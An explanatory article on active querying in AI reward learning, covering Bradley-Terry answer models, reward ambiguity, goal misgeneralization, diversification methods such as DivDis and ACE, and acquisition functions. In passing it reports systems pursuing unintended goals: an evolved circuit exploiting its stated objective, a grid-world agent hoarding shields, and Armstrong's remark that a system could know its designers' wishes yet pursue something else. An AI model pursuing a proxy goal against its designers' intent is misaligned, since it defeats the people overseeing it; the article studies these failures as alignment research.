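# Asking people to label ambiguous cases: active querying in AI value learning and its limits

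## Why a learned reward can fit the data in more than one way, and what asking adds

Active querying is a machine learning method in which a system chooses the cases that a person will judge, instead of taking them at random. It belongs to *reward learning*, which uses human judgements to infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. The system then tries to score highly on that function. A reward function learned this way, instead of written by hand, is a *reward model*. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and the ones already collected often leave it unclear what the person cares about. Active querying asks the person next about a case that could resolve this uncertainty.

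### Learning a reward instead of writing one

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a real case, in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit on a physical board. The resulting circuit used the board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillations from nearby machines. This met the stated goal, which did not specify where the signal should come from.

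People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify, so designers collect judgements of examples. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) surveys the forms a query can take, and two matter most here. A *label* is a verdict on a single case, either good or bad or a number on a scale. A *comparison* is a choice of the better of two cases. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips one to two seconds long, because in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores.

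To learn from a comparison, a system needs an *answer model*: the assumed probability of each answer, given a reward function. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(x)$ for the total reward of behaviour $x$, and $x \succ y$ for the event that the person picks $x$ over $y$. Then

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{R(x)}}{e^{R(x)} + e^{R(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(y))}}$$

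When two options have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers the first is 0.5. If the first leads by one point, the probability is 0.73, and if it leads by three points, 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting a reward model works backwards from people's choices, adjusting the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the probability at 0.95, however large the gap, which fits the fact that raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy questions.

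The formula uses only the difference in reward between options. Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no prediction, so no set of comparisons can reveal the constant. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant does not change which option is best.

### The household robot

Other kinds of ambiguity do change which option is best. Suppose a household robot fetches things around a flat. Every route it has driven while its owner watched was both quiet and clear of the rug, and the owner praised each one. Three hypotheses fit this record. Under A, the owner cares only about quiet, and a quiet route earns one point. Under B, the owner cares only about the rug, and a route that stays off it earns one point. Under C, the owner cares about both equally, and each is worth half a point. The designers' *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis at the outset, is 0.4 for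 A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.

Every praised route earns one point under all three hypotheses, so all three make the praise equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results sum to one. Because that probability is the same for all three, the priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 don't change, and more praise on such routes wouldn't change them either.

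A reward is *ambiguous* when several reward functions fit all the data so far but disagree on some new case. Here the new case is a choice between a quiet route over the rug and a noisy route around it. Hypothesis A favours the quiet route by one point, hypothesis B favours the noisy route by one point, and hypothesis C scores them equally. Suppose the owner always picks the higher-scoring route and tosses a coin on a tie. If the owner picks the quiet route, B is ruled out, the probability of A rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and C stays at 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an owner who cares only about the rug, as in B, would still pick the quiet route 27% of the time, so the same answer raises A only to 0.58 and leaves B at 0.22 and C at 0.20. How much one answer shifts the probabilities depends on how reliable the person is under the answer model.

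### When ambiguity does harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, in unlimited quantity. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The paper treats the intended use, such as computing the best behaviour, as a second function $g$. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. If the flat always offers a route that is quiet and clear of the rug, the robot can take it under any of the three hypotheses and never needs to ask. The ambiguity is no longer harmless if somebody moves a bookcase and only the two mixed routes remain.

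Their theorems also give a reason to ask people for comparisons instead of only watching what they do. Suppose a hall door is open half the time. The owner's habit of using the hall reveals, at best, the average value of going that way. A reward of one point whether the door is open or shut fits the habit, and so does a reward of two points when it is open and none when it is shut. In a new flat where the door is always shut, the first reward function still gives one point for going that way, while the second gives none. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the environment changes in enough places, data of this kind leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained there. People who compare complete episodes see how each one turned out, so their answers can show whether going that way is worth more when the door is open.

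Skalse and colleagues also show, more surprisingly, that comparisons containing mistakes reveal more than perfect ones. A person who never errs picks the quiet route over the noisy one whether it is better by one point or three. A person who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts picks it 73% of the time when the difference is one point and 95% when it is three, so the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the preference. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result needs unlimited data and exactly this pattern of error. Real people are unlikely to supply either.

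Trained systems can settle on the wrong goal when several goals serve equally well in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world where apples earned a point, collisions with monsters lost one, and shields gave protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart, since the agent had received points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The longer episodes fixed the problem by supplying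 the missing cases, which active querying tries to find on purpose.

### The loop and its assumptions

The method runs as a loop:

1. Fit reward functions to the judgements collected so far.
2. Find the rival hypotheses: the different reward functions that all fit.
3. Pick a query on which they disagree. An *acquisition function*, a formula that scores possible queries, makes the choice. A common one is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function from hearing the answer.
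4. Ask the person.
5. Update the probability of each rival in the light of the answer.
6. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out or the remaining rivals agree on everything that matters.

In the robot example, if the owner never errs, an answer in favour of the quiet route leaves both hypotheses A and C possible. The robot can try to separate them by offering two quiet routes, one over the rug and one around it. An owner who cares about both quiet and the rug (C) always picks the route around it, while an owner who cares only about quiet (A) picks at random, so a pick of the route over the rug rules out C. Repeating the first question can also separate them, because a pick of the noisy route would rule out A.

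Later work has kept this loop. The algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) repeatedly computes a query, gets a label and updates its belief until the query budget runs out. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also retrains the system's behaviour on the new reward, which supplies new material for questions, but it picks the pairs at random. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that the number of possible pairs grows too fast for anyone to label them all, which is one reason to choose them carefully. A thousand clips make 499,500 pairs. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average query; at four seconds each, those pairs would take about 555 hours.

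The loop depends on four assumptions, one of which is that the right hypothesis is among the rivals. Suppose the owner wants the robot kept away from a sleeping baby and doesn't care about noise or the rug. The quiet route happens to pass farther from the cot, so the owner picks it. The probability of hypothesis A rises to 0.8, and the robot is now more confident but still wrong. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) note in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a learner that keeps probabilities over hypotheses becomes unsure about the right cases only if it has the right variables, and that supplying them is hard in practice.

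The loop also assumes that the person has a view to report. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counts as evidence that the rewards are close, or as impossible to compare, which excludes the pair from the data. The second option keeps forced guesses out of the data, as long as people without a view use it.

The model of how people answer also has to be right. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tests for learning from preferences, warns that fitting Bradley-Terry without knowing a teacher's errors and biases can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher prefers. A newer criticism is that the standard model assumes people respond only to total reward, regardless of what they pay attention to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives each feature of each query its own weight for how much it affects the answer. An owner watching two clips of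 the robot may not notice the rug, but under the standard model the choice still counts as evidence about how much the rug matters.

Finally, asking must not change the person's view. If the owner had never thought about the rug before being asked, the answer may be a constructed preference, one formed in response to the question, and nothing in the loop distinguishes it from a settled preference.

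### Unfamiliar cases and disputed cases

A system might stop and ask because a case is unfamiliar or because its hypotheses give conflicting answers about the case. Taylor and colleagues compare their own problem, spotting cases that the training data leave underdetermined, with an approach that detects novelty and then acts cautiously, and they hold that the underlying technical challenge is the same. The robot example suggests that the two tests can still pick out different cases. A new floor lamp in the hall is unfamiliar, but none of the three hypotheses is about lamps, so no answer about the lamp could shift their probabilities. The rug may already be familiar to the robot's sensors from mapping the flat while nobody was home, but the hypotheses give conflicting answers about it.

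Asking about everything unfamiliar wastes the person's patience. Soares imagines a system, trained on examples of happy people, that spends its first week asking its operators about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy-looking figures need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. Asking only about cases where the hypotheses disagree misses any feature that none of them includes. If the lamp is an heirloom and no hypothesis accounts for that, only a check for novelty will flag it. Novelty is therefore most useful as a warning that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete.

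A question from a system is not by itself a sign that the system has found an ambiguity. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before doing a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, the model still asked, in one case for the value of the number 6, because it had learned to ask as a routine.

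### From experimental design to questions about values

The idea of choosing which data to collect is much older than its use in learning human values. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) says that statisticians call it "optimal experimental design" and credits papers by Angluin (1988) and Littlestone with bringing it into machine learning. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), the choice between the names "active learning" and "experimental design" is often arbitrary, though active learners usually pick from a finite pool of cases and experimental designers from a continuous range. The tutorial also notes that by 2005 Chu and Ghahramani had discussed choosing preference questions by the information they would yield.

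Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, adopted the idea and illustrated it with an old parable about tanks. In Taylor and colleagues' version, a neural network learned to separate photographs of Soviet and American tanks. Its makers then noticed that it had learned to detect brightness, because every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud. Taylor and colleagues explain that an active learner would keep every hypothesis that still fits the data and ask for a label on an American tank in sunshine. That one label would eliminate the brightness hypothesis. They doubted that existing methods would work for human values, because those methods mostly assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or future cases drawn from the same source as the training data. The second assumption can fail if, for example, an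 army learns of the classifier and repaints its tanks.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (*Distill*, 2019) proposes aligning AI by asking people a large number of questions about what they want, training a model of their values on the answers, and optimising the AI system against that model. The questions have to change as the system learns new kinds of action, because the model is accurate only where it has relevant answers to generalise from. The paper argues against writing rules instead, on the grounds that values are tangled up with facts, people often cannot state the rule behind a sound intuition, and values differ between cultures and situations.

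If people answered every such question reliably, only the machine-learning side of the plan would remain uncertain. The paper gives several reasons why they will not. Quick answers carry cognitive and ethical biases. Some questions need expertise the person lacks, such as whether a given injury amounts to malpractice, and others, such as how to design a city's transit system, need more thought than anyone can give on the spot. What counts as a correct answer can also vary between communities. The paper proposes starting experiments immediately, with people playing the part of the machines, so that researchers can learn which ways of asking produce better answers without waiting for the AI systems to be ready.

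## Finding the cases on which the possible rewards disagree

The household robot's designers wrote its three hypotheses themselves, and it was easy to see which choice of routes would separate them. A system that learns from camera images must produce its own hypotheses. Most of the experiments below use image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes. A classifier that sorts outcomes into good and bad is a crude reward function that gives one point for a good outcome and none for a bad one.

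### Posteriors and ensembles

Statisticians call the probabilities that come out of Bayes' rule the *posterior*. In principle, the posterior is all a learner needs to find ambiguous cases, because every hypothesis that fits the data keeps some probability and the learner can compare their predictions on a new case. But in a neural network, every setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is a separate hypothesis. With millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so researchers sample from an approximation. One method that takes little computation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeatedly switches off random parts of a trained network and records its prediction. Each thinned-out network represents one hypothesis.

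A simpler method is to use an *ensemble*, in which the designers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the trained networks' outputs on new cases. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models to choose their queries.

The members of an ensemble can end up too alike. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. Most of the water birds appear in front of water and most of the land birds in front of land. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed the exceptions from the labelled photographs, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a classifier handles worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below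 the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding a step that picks the better member with a few well-chosen labels raised this only to 36.0%.

Random starting weights change where training begins, but training still favours the rule that is easiest to learn, which here is the background. All the ensemble members learn that shortcut and differ only in details. They give the same wrong answer for a water bird in a forest, and their agreement looks like confidence. Adding more members does little if none of them has learned to use the bird itself.

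A single classifier's own uncertainty can mislead in the same way. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a classifier that draws a straight line between two classes. As a small example, suppose each photograph is described by two numbers, one for the bird's shape and one for the background, and a positive shape number always means a water bird. The labelled photographs are at (1, 1), a water bird on water, and at (−1, −1), a land bird on land. The line that separates them by the widest margin is where the two numbers add up to zero, so the classifier gives the background as much weight as the bird's shape. A water bird deep in a forest, at (1, −3), is on the wrong side of the line and as far from it as the labelled photographs are. A learner that asks for labels on the photographs nearest the line will therefore skip this one.

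Milder exceptions, such as (1, −1), lie on the line, so asking about uncertain cases can still help if the pool contains enough of them. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues found the same confident errors with Bayesian logistic regression, which keeps a posterior over possible lines. As a partial remedy, they average the uncertainty over all the photographs from one source, such as a country or a camera, and ask about the sources with the highest averages. A region with unfamiliar pairings of bird and background should have a high average, even where the scores of individual photographs are misleading. This improved worst-group accuracy over standard active learning, but it needs source records that track the relevant differences. Recording the country may not help distinguish Portugal from Spain, for example, because photographs from both may show much the same birds in much the same places.

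### One network trained to disagree with itself

Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, trains the rivals to differ. One network turns each image into a set of features, and several small output layers, or *heads*, each predict a label from those features. Training uses labelled *source* images and unlabelled *target* images, which come from the conditions the system will meet later. Every head has to get the source images right, while each pair of heads has to give statistically independent answers on the target images. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, adds up three terms over the heads $i$ and the pairs of heads $i, j$:

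$$L = \sum_i \left(E_i + \lambda_2 S_i\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}$$

The term $E_i$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rises when head $i$ gives the correct label of a source image a low probability. The term $M_{ij}$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the target images:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b)\,\log \frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}$$

Here $P_{ij}(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ answers $a$ while head $j$ answers $b$, and $P_i(a)$ and $P_j(b)$ are how often each head gives that answer overall. If the two heads' answers were independent, every fraction would equal 1 and the mutual information would be zero. The term $S_i$ keeps each head's overall share of labels close to an expected share. Without it, a head could satisfy the other terms by giving every target image the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much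 each term counts.

Rewarding heads only for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features, because one head could rely on the same feature as another and always output the opposite answer on the target images. A mutual information penalty is as large for this pair as for two identical heads, because one head's answer still determines the other's.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Training can push one head to sort by animal and the other to sort by background. The label of a single cow in the desert then shows which head is right. The method finds such images by adding up the distances between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, for every target image $x$. A person labels the few images with the largest totals, and the method keeps the head that got most of them right.

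Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels to choose between two heads, although one was enough on a task that joined pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles. On the altered Waterbirds set, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 36.0% for the ensemble that also used labels. The labels helped little unless there was a good hypothesis to choose. On the task with digits and vehicles, a person could also choose without any new labels, by looking at heat maps that showed which half of the picture each head relied on.

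Results were weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. DivDis reached 55.0% there, while JTT reached 81.1%. JTT is an earlier method that trains one classifier and then retrains it with extra weight on its mistakes. It needed group labels to choose good settings, though, and fell to 40.6% when the designers tuned it on average accuracy alone.

### Smiling faces marked HAPPY

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) turned the task into a public test. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works at the company on how systems should extend their goals to new situations. Each of the benchmark's HappyFaces images shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face the word SAD. A classifier trained on them could learn either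 to recognise expressions or to read the words, because the labels fit both.

The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of face and word. Entrants have to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, without being told which combination each unlabelled image contains. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the system has few images it can use to distinguish the two features.

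The classifiers are scored on a separate set with equal numbers of all four combinations, where 0.75 is a poor result. Two identical copies of a text classifier would label every image correctly for text and half of them correctly for expression, which averages 0.75. Two classifiers that label the matching images correctly and guess on the conflicting ones would also average 0.75. Aligned AI therefore counts only performance above 0.75 as meaningful. It set two targets. One was the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers pass 0.9, and the other was the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that a perfect entry would score 1. Its best stated results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 for the average. These were the company's own figures for a method it had not yet published.

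Once the two classifiers exist, the system can show a person one conflicting image, say an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, and ask for its label. Aligned AI points out that the answer also identifies which goal the designers had in mind, and so settles every other conflicting image. A system that only detected an odd image and asked about it would get one label for the same effort. The claim holds as long as there are exactly two candidate goals and the person makes no mistake. With eight candidates, the system would need at least three yes-or-no answers.

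In the comments, a reader addressed as Koen argued that the benchmark is a task of grouping similar images, known as semi-supervised clustering. An ordinary clustering program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups. The labelled images would identify the smiling HAPPY and unsmiling SAD groups, and the other two groups could be paired with these in either of two ways, giving two classifiers. Koen expected a specialised clustering method to do better. If the ordinary program failed, he added, that might suggest that preparing for every possible split requires more than two classifiers.

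In another exchange, someone planning a contest around the benchmark asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images and training one classifier on the half with the text and the other on the half with the face. The reply was to ask entrants not to cheat in this way, since cropping would use their own knowledge of what the features are. Koen observed that anyone buying a safety product would want its makers to use such knowledge. Aligned AI answered that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitor that would run on top of a system built by engineers who know the domain, and would catch the splits those engineers had not expected.

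### What the unlabelled data have to contain

The number of features in HappyFaces is a human judgement. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an even simpler task, in which one zero above another is labelled "zero" and one 1 above another is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also classify the images, as would hundreds of other fragments. The unlabelled data determine which hypotheses are worth telling apart. If many of the unlabelled images show a zero above a 1, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits, whereas images of digits with one half swapped would call for a different split.

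The mix rate matters for the same reason. When expression and text conflict in half of the unlabelled HappyFaces images, they are independent, and the correct pair of classifiers has zero mutual information. At a mix rate of 10%, the same two classifiers agree on 90% of the images. If there are equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so DivDis penalises the correct pair.

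ACE, the later published form of Aligned AI's method, avoids this by requiring less disagreement. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the designers state a minimum mix rate. Suppose they state 10% and there are 1,000 unlabelled images. ACE finds the 50 images on which the first head already leans most strongly towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and the 50 on which they lean most strongly the other way. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 images and does not push them to disagree on the rest.

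Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and with D-BAT, a method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, over six datasets. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, where their assumptions hold, and both did worse at other rates. With its minimum mix rate set to 10%, ACE beat the others when the true rate was 10%. With the minimum set to 50%, it beat them at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. So designers still have to know something about how often the features conflict, although Daniels and colleagues also offer a way to estimate this without labels.

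Aligned AI also tried ACE on a system that acts. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the training levels always placed the coin at the far right, so fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. The new levels put the coin in random places and gave no information about reward. ACE produced both candidate rewards and showed a person a high-scoring image for each, and the person's choice between the two images gave it a single bit of feedback. Aligned AI used a crude agent that only ran and jumped to the right as the baseline. An ordinary trained agent beat this baseline by a small margin. An agent that pursued both goals without asking doubled that margin, and the agent that received the person's answer more than quadrupled it.

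The approach looks more delicate in an independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested DivDis and D-BAT with different unlabelled data and networks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method best, and by up to 20 points with the second-best network instead of the best. The two choices also interact. By changing only the unlabelled data, the researchers could make one network succeed while another did no better than guessing, and then reverse the result.

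Koen worried that the method might need more than two classifiers, which suggests adding heads. A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues gives this some support. They trained 20 heads to divide points on a plane, and together the heads covered the straight lines that fitted the data. But on image tasks, Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two. Extra heads give the method more chances to find the right hypothesis, but nothing in the method steers them towards it.

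Even unlimited data may not supply that reason. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes a theorem about learners that collect data from several environments in the hope that only the true feature will predict the label in all of them. If the misleading correlation looks the same in every environment, the true feature can be impossible to identify, however much data the learner has. A few environments that differ can therefore help more than many similar ones.

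### Deep values and shallow preferences

The same ambiguity arises when a language model infers what a user wants from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose chosen doctors all take time to explain the options and all practice family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values having a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors. These conclusions lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a surgeon, because only the first gives a reason to prefer a surgeon who explains the options.

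Their benchmark creates this situation on purpose. A *deep value* is something people endorse on reflection, such as justice or not harming others. A *shallow preference* is a matter of taste, such as formal or informal language. In the examples, a user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that pursues justice and speaks informally. The test questions swap the styles, so the user must choose between an assistant that avoids harm but speaks informally and one that pursues justice but speaks formally. The score is the share of test questions on which the model predicts that the user will follow the deep value. Each of nine models was tested on 400 such combinations, with ten test questions per combination at each of three numbers of examples (5, 20 and 40), for a total of 12,000 prompts per model.

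The models followed the deep value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and telling them outright to generalise the deep value:

| Model | Followed the deep value, plain question | Change with step-by-step reasoning (points) | Change when told to use the deep value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
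| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | −3 | +4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | −7 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | −14 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | −4 | +3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | −4 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | −5 | +4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | −5 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | −1 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | −2 | +4 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected, because every example fits both explanations and 40 of them separate the two no better than 5. In the same way, more praise on quiet, rug-free routes taught the robot nothing. Results varied more by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) 42% of the time.

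The examples alone don't make the shallow answer wrong, so 0.30 is not an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that predicting the value is not always reasonable, because values are harder to see than style and do not always guide choices. Their checks with human participants confirmed that people can tell deep values from shallow preferences and can match each option to its value. The participants did not do the main task, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

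The results with the explicit instruction are harder to dismiss, because the models averaged 0.33 even when the instruction removed any doubt about which kind of rule to apply. They did well when told which values the options embodied, so the difficult part seems to be inferring the value from the choices. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

The benchmark also excludes the best response for active querying, which is to ask about the ambiguity. The prompt required even a model that recognised the ambiguity to answer only "Option A" or "Option B". The scores therefore show which hypothesis the models default to when they have to guess, but not whether they could have listed both.

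Ashkinaze and colleagues put their examples in the prompt and did no further training. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a similar failure in a model trained on preferences. The researchers trained a small Llama model to choose between two hotels, using data in which the better-rated hotels tended to have particular street numbers. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to use the street numbers, so it chose badly when the researchers removed or reversed that link.

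### Noticing that a concept no longer fits

Armstrong calls what happens in all these cases *model splintering*, meaning that the features on which someone built a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal to cases where this has happened. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do it, as with a car painted a new colour, which is still a car. There can also be several, and in the AXRP interview he gives temperature as an example. The old idea of a hot day developed into one concept in physics, a relation between energy and entropy, and another in neuroscience, the way heat feels.

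In 2026 Armstrong argued that current systems are weak at the step before this, noticing that a break has occurred. He divides the work into recognising that a situation doesn't fit, picking out the concepts that matter in it, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing because so much of their training text consists of it. People do the first two steps largely without words. A model given a description has to accept the describer's choice of what to mention, and the same relationship can sound loving or like slavery depending on what the describer leaves out.

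Armstrong's illustration adapts the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, that a scientist had defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. In his version, a listener then grabbed "one of his fellows" by the neck and said that this one was no human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. Although it mentioned Diogenes and recommended using a chicken next time, it did not raise the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken.

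This is thin evidence, since it comes from one prompt to one model, with no human readers for comparison, and most people would probably also take a "fellow" to be a person. Armstrong accepted that the wording misleads but replied that this is the point, since systems will meet misleading descriptions, some of them deliberate. One commenter objected that the onlookers in the story could see the chicken, while the model got only a few words. On this view, the model lacked information more than judgement, and a system that could see the scene would pass. Armstrong agreed that a good scene describer would solve this case but doubted that such describers would be reliable in general. He cited self-driving cars, which he thinks still need human oversight because they cope poorly with novel situations. Another commenter thought that language models do generalise worse than people but that critics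 exaggerate the gap. Armstrong conceded that both sides can find strong confirmation of their own view in the same record of systems that keep improving and keep failing in new places.

A different objection came from a commenter on the CoinRun result, who argued that any system capable of real science must be able to see that two hypotheses fit its evidence and design a test between them. If it found a coin in an unusual place, it would try both goals or ask somebody. Systems too limited to do this would also be too limited to be very dangerous. This is a good argument for hypotheses about the world, but Armstrong argues for treating values separately, because a wrong factual model eventually makes a wrong prediction, while nothing in the world corrects a wrong idea of what people want. A system can also work out what its designers would have wanted and still pursue something else, so he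 would make the ability to extend values part of its goals from the start.

### A feature that no hypothesis contains

That lack of correction matters most when the right hypothesis is missing. Benoit and colleagues treat the search for hypotheses as the critical stage because, if it misses the right one, the questions that follow can only distinguish between wrong ones.

Suppose someone wants a HappyFaces classifier to detect whether people really are happy, and some of the smiles are forced. One head learns the text and the other learns the expression. Both label a forced smile marked HAPPY as happy, so the distance between their predictions is zero and the image ranks last for labelling. All 16 queries go to images in which the expression and the text conflict. If three of those show forced smiles marked SAD, and the person labels them sad, the expression head gets 13 right and the text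 head gets three. DivDis keeps the expression head because it selects the more accurate of the two. Its three errors are the only sign that neither head learned to detect real happiness, and they look just like labelling mistakes.

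## Choosing which question to ask, and when to stop

DivDis ranks images by how far apart its heads' predictions are, which is one of several acquisition functions. The choice of function matters because the system may learn nothing from an answer that nobody could predict, and even when it does learn something, its behavior may not change.

### Three questions for the household robot

The robot starts again from its three hypotheses: the owner cares only about quiet (A, with probability 0.4), only about the rug (B, 0.4) or about both equally (C, 0.2). Suppose that an owner who finds one route a point better than another picks it 90% of the time, and tosses a coin between routes with equal points. This is the Bradley-Terry model with every reward multiplied by about 2.2. The robot can ask one of three questions:

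- The *trade-off* query sets a quiet route over the rug against a noisy route around it. The owner picks the quiet route with probability 0.9 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.5 under C.
- The *obvious* query sets a quiet route around the rug against a noisy route over it. The owner picks the first with probability 0.9 under all three hypotheses.
- The *lookalike* query compares two routes that are alike on both counts. The owner picks either with probability 0.5 under all three.

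Only the trade-off query can teach the robot anything, because the other two have the same answer probabilities under every hypothesis.

### Unpredictable answers

The simplest acquisition function is *predictive uncertainty*, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The system predicts an answer $a$ by averaging over its hypotheses, $P(a) = \sum_R P(R)\,P(a \mid R)$, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy, in bits:

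$$H(a) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

With two options, entropy ranges from zero bits when the answer is certain to one bit when both answers are equally likely. In the trade-off query, the probability of "quiet" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the entropy is one bit. The lookalike query also has an entropy of one bit, because the owner would choose at random with even odds. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish uncertainty about what the owner wants from randomness in the owner's answer.

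This confusion can stop learning. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that learn from demonstrations in small grid worlds. The system picks a starting square, and an expert shows how to move from there. One grid had a jail that nobody could leave, so every move in it was equally good and the expert's choice was as unpredictable as possible. An earlier method, which picked the starting square where the expert's moves had the highest entropy, chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain found the best behaviour within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

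*Volume removal*, long a popular choice in robotics, has the same weakness. After an answer $a$, the hypotheses' updated probabilities add up to $P(a)$ before Bayes' rule rescales them, so the answer has removed $1 - P(a)$ of the total. Volume removal picks the query that removes the most on average:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\bigl(1 - P(a)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2$$

The trade-off and lookalike queries both score 0.5, the maximum for a query with two options. Like predictive uncertainty, the formula depends only on the overall chance of each answer. With two options, the two formulas always rank queries in the same order.

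In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query with identical options maximizes the volume removal objective, whatever the hypotheses are. They attribute the method's past success to imperfect search, which usually stops at a query that beats its near neighbours. That query may be more informative than the true maximum.

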